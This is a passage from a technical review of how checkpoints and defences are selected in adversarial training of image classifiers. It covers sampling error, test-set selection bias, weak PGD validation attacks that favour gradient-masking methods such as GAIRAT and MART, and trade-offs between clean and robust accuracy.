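If two models are tested on the same 1,000 images and disagree on 100 of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is one percentage point. If the first model is right on 55 of those 100 images and the second is right on the other 45, the first leads by one point, which is weak evidence that it is better. A split of 60 to 40 gives a two-point lead, which is fairly strong evidence. The standard error would have been 2.2 points if each model had been tested on its own random sample of 1,000 images.

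The 10% figure is only an illustration, and researchers can count the disagreements between their own checkpoints. Checkpoints from successive epochs late in training probably disagree less often than two networks trained by different methods. If d were 20%, the standard error on 1,000 images would be 1.4 points. PGD's random starting point also adds some noise, since a second attack on the same checkpoint can succeed on a slightly different set of images.

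Even the full test set is too small to distinguish models with very similar accuracy. If two models disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.3 points on 10,000 images. Researchers would need 16,000 images for a half-point difference to equal two standard errors. A validation set of 1,000 images is enough to find the peak in a run that later loses eight points, but which epoch near the peak gets selected is largely a matter of chance.

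### What validation costs

Most of the compute goes to gradients for the attack. In PGD-10 training, each image takes ten gradient evaluations for the attack and one for the parameter update, so an epoch on 50,000 images takes 550,000 evaluations. The table shows what one validation check per epoch adds.

| Validation images | Attack | Gradient evaluations | Addition to training |
|---|---|---|---|
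| 1,000 | PGD-10 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1,024 | PGD-40 | 40,960 | 7% |
| 10,000 | PGD-10 | 100,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | PGD-40 | 400,000 | 73% |

Measured times agree well with this count. Rice, Wong and Kolter published their code and training logs as *robust overfitting* (2020). In one logged run, a ResNet-18 took about 277 seconds to train for an epoch and about 52 seconds to evaluate on the 10,000 test images under PGD-10, or 19% as long.

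With a fixed compute budget, a larger validation set means a shorter attack. PGD-40 on 1,000 images takes as much compute as PGD-10 on 4,000, and the larger set would halve the sampling error. The better choice depends on whether PGD-10 ranks the candidate models correctly.

Researchers can also reduce the compute each check takes. The score depends only on whether the attack succeeds, so the attack can drop an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. If the network gets 18% of clean images and 47% of attacked images wrong, this saves between 18% and 47% of the gradient evaluations. Checking every fifth epoch before the first learning-rate drop and every epoch after it would save more, with little risk of missing the peak accuracy.

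### Choosing on the test images

When researchers select on test data, they keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images and report its results on the same images. The network never trains on these images, so the leakage is much weaker than if it did, but the selected checkpoint's score is inflated, and no unused images remain for measuring its accuracy without that bias.

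Researchers probably choose models on the test set for convenience rather than to save compute. They want to plot robust accuracy on the test images throughout training, and once they have the curve, its highest point is easy to read off. Using the test set rarely saves compute, since attacking 1,000 validation images takes a tenth of the work of attacking the test set, according to the table.

In Rice and colleagues' code, the CIFAR-10 script attacks the whole test set after each epoch and saves the parameters as "model_best" whenever robust accuracy on that set reaches a new high. To save a checkpoint chosen on validation images, the user has to turn on a separate option, which the SVHN script doesn't have.

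Rice and colleagues' comparison with TRADES also depends on picking checkpoints by their performance on the test set. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% under a 20-step attack, which they attribute to a checkpoint picked this way. When they picked a checkpoint of plain PGD training in the same way, its error under the same attack was 42.3%. The Wide ResNets they released are "best" checkpoints too. According to the notes in *robust overfitting*, their models ranked fifth overall and first among defences without extra data in AutoAttack's public ranking in April 2020.

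Rice and colleagues were open about all this and urged others to use validation sets. A test curve is also a reasonable way to measure how far robust accuracy falls during training, since a small bias at the peak makes little difference to a fall of eight points.

Researchers adopted Rice and colleagues' code more widely than their advice. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that published methods used inconsistent training settings, and they called for consistent ones to make comparisons fair. They reported results for the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and described them as test accuracy. According to the instructions published with their code, they adapted it from Rice and colleagues' code, and the recommended training command does not turn on validation. They therefore probably chose the checkpoint using the test images, although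 they advise researchers in their conclusion to tune settings on validation sets.

This hardly matters for their main finding, because changing the weight decay alone moved robust accuracy by up to seven points. It matters more for the small effects they measured. For instance, raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training changed PGD-10 accuracy by 0.15 to 0.29 points, a difference that selection and sampling noise can produce.

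Later papers follow the same practice, though not all describe it as openly as the 2025 paper on MemLoss. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) evaluated each epoch with PGD-10 and called the highest-scoring checkpoint "best". They mention no validation images in their description of the experimental setup.

Their results suggest that they used the test set to choose checkpoints. They compare the best and last checkpoints of about a dozen methods on four datasets. The two checkpoints' PGD-10 accuracies differ in 20 cases, and the best checkpoint is ahead in all 20. On CIFAR-100, one method's lead is 0.01 points, which is a single test image. Under each of the six other attacks, the last checkpoint is ahead at least once. Choosing the best checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on the test set would guarantee that it is never behind under PGD-10. With a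 separate validation set of ordinary size, the last checkpoint would probably have been ahead under PGD-10 too in a few of the closest cases.

Researchers who report using "validation" images don't always say which images those were. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) test defences by deliberately mislabelling a few training images. Their appendix on checkpoint selection says that they chose the checkpoint with the best "validation robust accuracy", but not where the validation images came from. Readers cannot tell from this whether the choice was independent of the test set. One more sentence giving the number and source of the images would be enough.

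Test data can also influence choices other than the checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues used separate images to pick checkpoints, but they reported test accuracy for each loss function, network size and activation function they tried, and built their strongest models by combining options from these experiments. Anyone who uses such results to choose among options is selecting on the test set, even if they use a separate validation set for early stopping.

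### How large the bias is

The inflation is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose that K checkpoints have the same true robust accuracy μ, and that each measured score is μ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the highest score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k s_k] = \mu + m_K\,\sigma$$

where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

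If ten checkpoints had independent errors on 10,000 images, σ would be the standard error of a single score, 0.50 points, and the winner's score would be too high by 1.54 × 0.50, or about 0.77 points. Their errors are not independent, however, because all ten are tested on the same images. If that set of images is hard or easy, all the scores move together, which doesn't affect which is highest. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints contributes to the bias.

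That part follows from the rate of disagreement. If any two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.32 points. This difference combines the separate errors of the two checkpoints, so each checkpoint's error has a standard deviation of 0.32/√2, or 0.22 points. The bias is 1.54 × 0.22, or about 0.34 points. The table gives the bias, in points, for other numbers of candidates.

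| Equally good candidates | 1,000 images, 10% disagreement | 10,000 images, 10% disagreement | 10,000 images, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.86 | 1.92 |

If the winner were chosen from ten equally good checkpoints, reporting its validation score as the result would overstate its accuracy by about a percentage point, as the column for 1,000 images shows.

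Most of the 200 checkpoints from a 200-epoch run come from before the peak or well after it and have no realistic chance of being selected. The ones near the peak also differ in true accuracy, which reduces the bias because part of the selected checkpoint's lead comes from higher true accuracy.

The ResNet-18 run from the training logs gives a rough estimate of how much of the best checkpoint's lead comes from sampling error. The learning rate dropped at epoch 60, and over the next ten epochs robust accuracy on the test images ranged from 51.6% to 52.6%. The highest score, 52.63%, was 0.55 points above the average of the ten. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.44 points, about twice the 0.22 that sampling error would produce if any two checkpoints disagreed on 10% of the images. On that assumption, sampling error accounts for a quarter of the variance and roughly a quarter of the top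 score's lead, or 0.14 points, and the rest reflects real differences between epochs.

By the same figures, choosing among these ten epochs with 1,000 validation images would, on average, give a checkpoint about 0.3 points worse than the true best. With 10,000 images, the loss would be about 0.1 points. That 0.2-point gain would require holding out a fifth of the training data, which could easily lower accuracy by more than that.

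The bias may not cancel out when methods are compared, because it depends on how much a method's scores fluctuate and how many candidates its developers tried. On CIFAR-10, the method of Gui and colleagues had a PGD-10 accuracy of 57.63% at its best checkpoint and 57.31% at its last, while an earlier version of it had 56.85% at both. The new method therefore leads by 0.78 points at the best checkpoints and 0.46 at the last. Some of the extra 0.32 points may be a real advantage of the best checkpoint over the last, but measuring how much would require fresh images. Under AutoAttack, Gui and colleagues report an improvement of 0.33 points over rival methods other than the earlier version, about the size of the bias from choosing among ten equally accurate checkpoints.

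If researchers choose a model by its PGD-10 accuracy and report its AutoAttack accuracy on the same images, only part of the selection bias carries over. An image that the model barely classified correctly under PGD-10 may be misclassified under the stronger attack, so the AutoAttack figure is usually less inflated than the PGD-10 figure. Some bias remains because the images are the same.

### Rice and colleagues' experiment with withheld images

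The most direct evidence on how much it matters which images are used to choose a checkpoint comes from one training run. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and recorded robust error on the validation and test images throughout training. The two errors followed very similar curves. The checkpoint with the best validation score had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error. They concluded that choosing a checkpoint on the test images did not appear to overfit to them significantly.

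The gap of 0.2 points corresponds to 20 test images. It could not have been negative, because 46.7% is the lowest test error by definition. The checkpoint chosen on the test set may owe part of its score to luck, and the one chosen on 1,000 validation images may actually be slightly worse, but we can't tell from this experiment how much each effect contributes to the gap.

The result fits the calculation above. With ten equally good checkpoints and 10% disagreement, the expected gap is 0.34 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 across runs. The observed gap of 0.2 is therefore consistent with a bias of a third of a point or almost none, but it makes a bias of several points unlikely for this kind of choice. The result also shows that 1,000 images are enough to avoid robust overfitting.

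One run cannot show how the gap varies with the random seed, the choice of validation images, the dataset or the training method. It also doesn't cover researchers who use the test set to choose among dozens of settings, where having more candidates makes a lucky result more likely. More evidence would be easy to collect, because Rice and colleagues' code, with the validation option on, saves both checkpoints in the same run and records the test accuracy of each. Twenty such runs with different seeds and splits would reduce the uncertainty about the average gap to about 0.05 points.

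How much a gap of this size matters depends on the claim. Rice and colleagues' finding that plain PGD training can match TRADES is safe, since the PGD checkpoint was 1.1 points ahead and a plausible bias is smaller than that. A claim that PGD training is better would be less secure. When Gowal and colleagues compared the two methods using separate validation images and stronger attacks, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 51.91%, against 50.80% for PGD training. They also changed other parts of the setup, so the reversal can't be attributed to the validation images alone.

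### Reusing one test set for years

Hundreds of robustness papers have reported results on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and researchers build on the methods that scored well. The field can therefore select methods on the test set even if each study handles its own data correctly.

Rice and colleagues cite evidence from ordinary classifiers that selecting models on the test set does less harm than one might expect. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images, chosen to match the originals as closely as possible. The accuracy of existing models fell by 4 to 10 points. If years of selection on the old test set had caused the fall, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most, because they had benefited most from that selection. Instead, they lost less than older models. Recht and colleagues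 concluded that the fall probably came from small differences between the two sets of images.

The slow growth of m_K, roughly like √(2 ln K) for large K, helps explain this. In the table, going from ten equally good candidates to 10,000 raises the bias only from 0.34 to 0.86 points, as long as the models make similar mistakes. The formula assumes that researchers fix the candidates in advance. If they design each new model in response to earlier test scores, the bias can in theory grow faster, although the results on new CIFAR-10 images gave little sign of this.

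Recht and colleagues measured clean accuracy. Robust accuracy may behave differently, because scores near 50% have more sampling error than scores near 95%, and models trained by different methods may disagree on more images under attack. Testing this would require running the same attacks on published robust models using both the old and new images, and checking whether the models' ranking stays the same.

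## How the validation attack can favour some defences

Using separate validation images removes the bias of choosing on the test set, but the attack still changes between selection and the reported result, usually from PGD to AutoAttack. PGD overstates the robustness of almost every model, some much more than others. A defence against which PGD is unusually weak therefore has an advantage in selection, even if it is no more robust than the others.

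Write V for a candidate's accuracy under the validation attack, F for its accuracy under the final one, and g for the gap between them:

$$V(\theta) = F(\theta) + g(\theta)$$

Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy V means choosing the highest sum of robust accuracy F and gap g. Candidate A is therefore chosen over a more robust candidate B when g_A − g_B is greater than F_B − F_A. For example, if B has a robust accuracy of 52% and a gap of two points, it scores 54% in validation. If A has a robust accuracy of 49% and a gap of six points, it scores 55% and is chosen, although it is three points less robust. Researchers make many such choices while developing a defence, and a change that raises g looks just as good to them as one that raises F.

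### Wrong checkpoints and wrong rankings

The gap can vary between the checkpoints of one run and between methods, and these two kinds of variation affect published results differently.

Suppose that a run scores 53% under PGD and 50% under AutoAttack at epoch 101, then 54% under PGD and 47% under AutoAttack at epoch 140. Early stopping with PGD keeps the epoch 140 checkpoint, so the study reports 47% under AutoAttack. This is three points lower than it would have reported for epoch 101, because the weak validation attack selected the less robust checkpoint. The strong final attack gives a reliable figure for the checkpoint that the researchers kept, but it doesn't correct their choice of checkpoint.

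When researchers use PGD to choose between methods, or publish the PGD accuracy as their result, they favour the method with the larger gap. Most of the evidence is about this second effect, because papers often give both accuracies for finished models but rarely for every checkpoint of a run.

### Six combinations of losses

The training attack can raise a different loss from the one the parameter update lowers. Gowal and colleagues tried cross-entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the margin loss for the training attack, and combined each with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

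They then attacked the six networks in two ways. The weaker attack was PGD-40 on the margin loss. The stronger one combined two attacks from AutoAttack, each with five restarts of 100 steps, and MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong classes and had ten restarts of 200 steps. An image that withstands all of these has faced at least 3,000 gradient steps instead of 40. The results on CIFAR-10 without extra data were:

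| Training method | Loss in the training attack | PGD-40 | Stronger attacks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| Plain | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| TRADES | Kullback–Leibler | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| Plain | Kullback–Leibler | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |

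Plain training with the margin loss ranks first under PGD-40 but fifth under the stronger attacks. Choosing by PGD-40 would therefore give 48.79% accuracy under the stronger attacks instead of 52.76%, a loss of 3.97 points. With 500,000 extra photographs, the same combination ranks first under PGD-40, at 61.53%, and last under the stronger attacks, at 55.18%. The best of the six combinations reaches 59.45% under the stronger attacks, so the loss would be 4.27 points.

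These losses in accuracy are inferred from published test scores, because Gowal and colleagues did not use PGD-40 to select among the six models. With a validation set of the usual size, the outcome would also depend heavily on chance. The top five models in the table lie within 0.87 points of each other under PGD-40, which is less than the standard error of about one point for the difference between two models that disagree on 10% of 1,000 images. A random choice among those five would lose 1.65 points on average. PGD-40 therefore slightly favours the wrong model and hardly helps to find the right one, even though the five differ by almost four points under the stronger attacks.

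Gowal and colleagues see the large gaps as a sign of gradient masking. The gaps may arise because a network trained against the margin loss learns to resist the paths that attacks on this loss usually take, and the validation attack follows the same paths. The loss can't be the whole explanation, because MultiTargeted uses the margin loss too. But MultiTargeted has more steps, more starting points and explicit targets, and the published figures don't show which of these made the difference.

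### Why MART misleads PGD

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) gives more weight to images that are hard for the network to classify. Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to create moderate gradient masking. In an extreme case, a large Wide ResNet trained with MART and extra photographs was 71.08% accurate under PGD-20 but 60.63% accurate under their stronger attacks.

Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, tested a MART network against AutoAttack's component attacks one at a time. Its accuracy was 56.30% under AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 51.87% under the same search with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, and 51.28% under FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. Their own method, ARoW, had 56.37% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 55.17%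 with the DLR loss. ARoW was therefore nearly level with MART under the cross-entropy attack but 3.3 points ahead under the DLR attack.

MART's loss suggests why the cross-entropy attack does badly. To the usual −log p_y it adds a second term for the attacked image:

$$-\log p_y - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k\right)$$

The second term penalises the highest wrong-class probability, so training encourages the network to spread the remaining probability over many wrong classes. Cross-entropy depends only on p_y, so it can be high even when the correct class is still the most probable. Suppose one altered version of an image gives the correct class a probability of 30% and each of nine wrong classes about 8%. The network is still right, and the cross-entropy is 1.20. Another version gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 50%, so the network is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only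 0.80. PGD on the cross-entropy therefore favours the first version, which fails as an attack. The DLR and margin losses compare the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, so they are higher for the second version.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was less effective against this network than the cross-entropy attack, leaving 58.59% of images correctly classified. MART's gradients are evidently still useful if the attack uses a suitable loss.

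### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which also treats training images unequally. During the K steps of the training attack, it counts the number of times κ that the network still classifies the image correctly. A high count suggests that the image lies far from the decision boundary. The loss for that image then gets the weight

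$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

With λ = 0 and ten steps, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies from the start, 0.5 for an image with a count of five, and about 0.00005 for an image that withstands every step. Images that are already safe therefore have almost no effect on training.

In the published results, GAIRAT was more accurate under PGD-20 than plain adversarial training, with 53.76% against 46.73% at the last checkpoint and 57.81% against 51.96% at the best checkpoint. The paper concedes, however, that GAIRAT doesn't resist all attacks equally well.

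Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and changed PGD-20 only by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 43.89%, almost ten points below the published 53.76%. It was also below the 46.73% of plain adversarial training, so the change reverses the order of the two methods.

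Scaling the logits does not change the network's decisions, but it changes the direction in which PGD moves. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the correct logit down and each wrong logit up in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, the runner-up 0.8 and the eight other classes 0.2 each. The runner-up then gets only about 19% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 98%.

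The best multiplier for GAIRAT was 10, which suggests that its logits lie unusually close together. That would fit its weighting scheme, which gives almost no weight to images that the network already classifies correctly. Ordinary training keeps pushing the logits apart on those images. Hitaj and colleagues say that the scaling restores gradients that the training had masked, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's direction matters more than its size.

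The same multiplier weakens the attack on other models. Measured accuracy under attack rose from 46.73% to 52.61% for plain adversarial training, and from 46.79% to 68.63% for "friendly" adversarial training, a variant with milder training attacks. The logits of these models are probably already far enough apart that scaling them up makes the gradients vanish. A fair test has to use several multipliers on every model and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

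In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the error in ranking was larger still. They trained six methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network:

| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 67.27% | 46.41% | 20.86 |
| ARoW | 58.38% | 55.15% | 3.23 |
| MART | 57.84% | 51.84% | 6.00 |
| Plain adversarial training | 57.50% | 53.98% | 3.52 |
| HAT | 56.81% | 54.63% | 2.18 |
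| TRADES | 56.79% | 54.31% | 2.48 |

GAIRAT ranks first by almost nine points under PGD-20 but last under AutoAttack. Choosing it over ARoW would lower AutoAttack accuracy by 8.74 points, and the same mistake on SVHN would lower it by 13.67. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT ranks last even under PGD-20, so a defence whose robustness PGD greatly overestimates on one dataset may not be favoured on another.

The table also shows a smaller distortion. PGD-20 ranks plain adversarial training above TRADES, but AutoAttack reverses the order because accuracy falls about one point more for plain training than for TRADES when AutoAttack replaces PGD-20. The difference is similar in Gowal and colleagues' results (1.1 points) and in a matched pair of models from Pang and colleagues (0.8 points). Rice and colleagues found that early-stopped PGD training beat TRADES under a 20-step attack, and a difference of this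 size could account for that lead.

### Smaller distortions within a method

Pang and colleagues tested a way to weaken the training attack, in which PGD stops soon after the network misclassifies an image. The number of extra steps that it may take after this point goes up by one at two set epochs. They compared three versions with the full ten-step attack on a ResNet-18:

| Epochs at which the attack gains a step | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
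|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack throughout | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

The second shortened version has four points more clean accuracy than the full attack and only 0.36 points less robust accuracy under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, the loss in robust accuracy is 2.47 points. The full attack still ranks first under PGD-10, so selecting on robust accuracy alone would give the correct choice here. But a researcher using PGD-10 who was willing to give up half a point of robust accuracy for better clean accuracy would wrongly choose the shortened version.

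Label smoothing can have a similar effect. It lowers the correct class's target from 100% and shares the remainder among the classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Pang and colleagues found that, on a Wide ResNet, PGD-10 accuracy kept rising from 56.60% to 57.63% as they increased the smoothing from 0 to 0.4. AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 53.00% with a smoothing of 0.2 and was 52.71% at 0.4, so choosing the smoothing by PGD-10 would give an AutoAttack accuracy 0.29 points below the best. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under both attacks was highest with a smoothing of 0.3.

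In Gui and colleagues' results on fast adversarial training, the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy is sometimes less accurate than the last one under other attacks. For one earlier method, the checkpoint chosen by PGD-10 had an accuracy of 49.09% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on differences between logits, and the last had 49.42%. For their own method, ETA, the figures were 49.86% and 50.08%. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points could be due to chance, so these results show little more than that PGD-10 is a poor guide for choosing between nearly equal checkpoints.

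The differences between fast methods are larger. On Tiny-ImageNet, TDAT beat FGSM-MEP by 0.71 points under PGD-10 but trailed it by 0.83 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, ETA beat FGSM-MEP by 2.37 points under PGD-10 but trailed it by 0.86 under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Like GAIRAT, ETA reduces the weight of easy images. One of its components multiplies the loss on correctly classified images by a factor below 1. When Gui and colleagues lowered this factor from 0.8 to 0.1, PGD-10 accuracy rose from 57.63% to 62.53%. They list robust accuracies for these settings only under FGSM, FGSM with momentum, and PGD. The increase may reflect a real gain in robustness, but GAIRAT shows that reducing the weight of easy images can also raise PGD accuracy without making a network more robust. They used 0.8 in their main experiments, although selecting by PGD-10 accuracy alone would have favoured 0.1.

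### Stronger validation attacks

Gowal and colleagues recommend going beyond PGD-20 when evaluating models on the validation set, as well as on the test set. The several ways to do this differ widely in how much compute they need.

The simplest remedy is to give PGD more steps and restarts. This helps when the attack stops before it converges, but not when it maximises the wrong loss. Under five restarts of 40 steps, GAIRAT's accuracy at the last checkpoint fell only from 53.76% to 50.32%, still four points ahead of plain adversarial training. A fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

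The worst case comes from Brooks and colleagues, who used AutoAttack's improved PGD on the cross-entropy to choose settings for several defences that try to move the decision boundary away from the training images. The highest-scoring network had an accuracy of 49.26% under this attack but 0.13% under AutoAttack. DyART, a more elaborate defence, had an accuracy of 33.52% under the first attack and 33.24% under AutoAttack. The failed network's training loss estimated the distance to the boundary as a difference between logits divided by the size of that difference's gradient, and the parameter updates treated the divisor as a constant. The network could therefore lower its loss by making all its logits larger, which doesn't move the boundary but makes cross-entropy gradients vanish. This may explain the gap between the network's two accuracies, though Brooks and colleagues did not test it.

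A better use of the same compute is to change the loss, for example to the scale-invariant DLR loss of Croce and Hein:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_{π₁} and z_{π₃} are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example with logits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is −0.2/0.8, or −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives −2/8, so the loss is unchanged. Twenty steps on the cross-entropy followed by twenty on the DLR loss take no more compute than PGD-40, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands both. The results for MART suggest that this combination would reveal most of MART's gap. This is less certain for GAIRAT, because Hitaj and colleagues expected the DLR loss to matter but had not yet tried it.

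Researchers can also run AutoAttack itself on a limited number of images. For instance, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) evaluates each of its target models with AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. Doing this after every epoch would take more compute than the training. The table compares the compute each option takes, in epochs of PGD-10 training on 50,000 images. The AutoAttack estimate assumes that half the images withstand every attack and counts only the compute spent on those. It treats a query without a gradient as a third of a gradient evaluation.

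| Validation procedure | Compute in training epochs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, 1,000 images | 0.02 per checkpoint | Misses all the problems above |
| PGD-40 with five restarts, 1,000 images | 0.36 per checkpoint | Still follows the cross-entropy |
| 20 steps each on cross-entropy and DLR, 1,000 images | 0.07 per checkpoint | Few steps, no gradient-free attack |
| AutoAttack, 200 images | 0.65 per checkpoint | Too imprecise to separate similar models |
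| AutoAttack, 1,000 images | 3.2 per checkpoint | Too slow for every epoch |
| PGD-10 throughout, then AutoAttack on the top five, 1,000 images | About 20 per run of 200 epochs | The best candidate may miss the shortlist |

Two hundred images are too few to choose between models that differ by a point, but enough to estimate the gap between a model's accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. The researchers count the images that the network classifies correctly under PGD but misclassifies under AutoAttack. With gaps like those in Yang and colleagues' table, the standard error on 200 images would be about 1.3 points for plain adversarial training and 2.9 for GAIRAT. Their gaps differ by 17 points, so even this small test would show that GAIRAT's is larger.

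Re-ranking a shortlist usually gives the best protection for the compute, and published tables show how long the list needs to be. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the top two methods under PGD-20 include ARoW, the best method under AutoAttack. In Gowal and colleagues' results without extra data, the top three combinations under PGD-40 include the best one. With extra data, the best combination ranked fifth of six under PGD-40. A shortlist of three would have missed it and lost 1.04 points, compared with 4.27 points lost by taking the top scorer.

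Selecting models with AutoAttack causes a milder version of the original problem, because it favours any defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. AutoAttack's code flags some suspicious models, but a defence tuned against AutoAttack still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

### When a cheap attack is good enough

Selection is usually easier than in these cases, because researchers usually compare checkpoints or settings of one ordinary method, and PGD tends to rank those candidates well.

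The best evidence comes from two sets of results by Pang and colleagues. They trained 35 Wide ResNets with plain adversarial training or TRADES, varying settings such as weight decay and the activation function. The models fall into six groups, each with the same network size, training method and attack limit. In four of the six, the model with the highest PGD-10 accuracy also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy. In the other two, the model with the highest PGD-10 accuracy was 0.27 and 0.10 points below the best AutoAttack accuracy. The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 points, but PGD-10 accuracy ranged over nine points, so differences in the gap rarely changed which model had the highest AutoAttack accuracy.

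Gowal and colleagues' final models trained without extra data used TRADES with weight averaging. Their accuracy was about one percentage point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-40, an even smaller gap.

Other evidence for using attacks that need little compute is weaker than it looks. Croce and Hein attacked eight published CIFAR-10 models using PGD with three step sizes, with and without momentum, and using their own improved version, and the models came out in the same order every time. But all these attacks maximised the cross-entropy and used 100 steps and five restarts. The results therefore show that the step size hardly affects the ranking, but not that ten steps are enough or that other losses would give the same order. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares a combination of FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack and finds that nearly all its conclusions about training methods and architectures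 are the same under both. But most of its models had no adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced nearly all of those to below 10% accuracy, which left little room for the rankings to differ.

PGD seems to be reliable when the candidates share a training loss and a training attack, because the gaps between their PGD and AutoAttack accuracies are then similar. The large errors occurred when a candidate changed one of these, through the margin loss in the training attack, MART's extra loss term or GAIRAT's weights. New defences often make such changes, while their baselines are usually ordinary models with small gaps. Before using PGD-10 to tune such a defence or compare it with a baseline, researchers can run AutoAttack on a few hundred validation images for one model of each kind and check whether the gaps match.

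## What to maximise: clean accuracy, robust accuracy or several attacks at once

A better validation attack gives a more accurate estimate of robust accuracy, but researchers still have to decide whether to maximise it. Most of the studies described so far kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under one attack and ignored clean accuracy. Under that rule, a gain of a tenth of a point in robust accuracy outweighs any loss of clean accuracy. Other rules weight the two differently, and each favours a different kind of defence.

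| Quantity | What it measures | Defences it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered images classified correctly | Those trained with weak attacks or none |
| Robust accuracy | Images classified correctly under one attack | Those that give up clean accuracy to resist that attack |
| Robust loss (minimised) | Average cross-entropy on attacked images | Those with cautious predictions |
| Weighted mean | Clean and robust accuracy, with fixed weights | Those with high clean accuracy and moderate robustness |
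| Robust accuracy with a floor | Robust accuracy among candidates with enough clean accuracy | Those just above the floor |
| Worst case | Images classified correctly under every one of several attacks | Those without a weak spot |

The next table shows three invented checkpoints from one run. The ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the change to the image, and the fourth column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

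| Checkpoint (invented) | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | Both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | Mean of clean and ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 46% | 38% | 67.0% |
| B | 82% | 51% | 40% | 66.5% |
| C | 79% | 49% | 44% | 64.0% |

The mean selects A, robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack selects B, and the worst case selects C. A suits a system that mostly receives ordinary images, B suits one whose attackers make only ℓ∞ changes, and C suits one whose attackers can use either kind of change.

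Small changes to a rule can also change which model it selects. If the weight on clean accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.45, B overtakes A. Maximising ℓ∞ accuracy selects A if clean accuracy must be at least 85%, but B if it must be at least 80%.

### Trading clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Clean accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing models in adversarial training. In the main run of Rice and colleagues, clean error was still falling while robust error rose by eight points, so selecting by clean accuracy would have favoured a late, overfitted checkpoint. It can also lead to setting a hyperparameter too high. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) describes a method with an adjustable weight on clean images. Small weights raised clean accuracy a little with almost no loss of robustness, but very large ones substantially lowered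 accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack.

The simplest compromise is a weighted mean:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_w = w\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{robust}}$$

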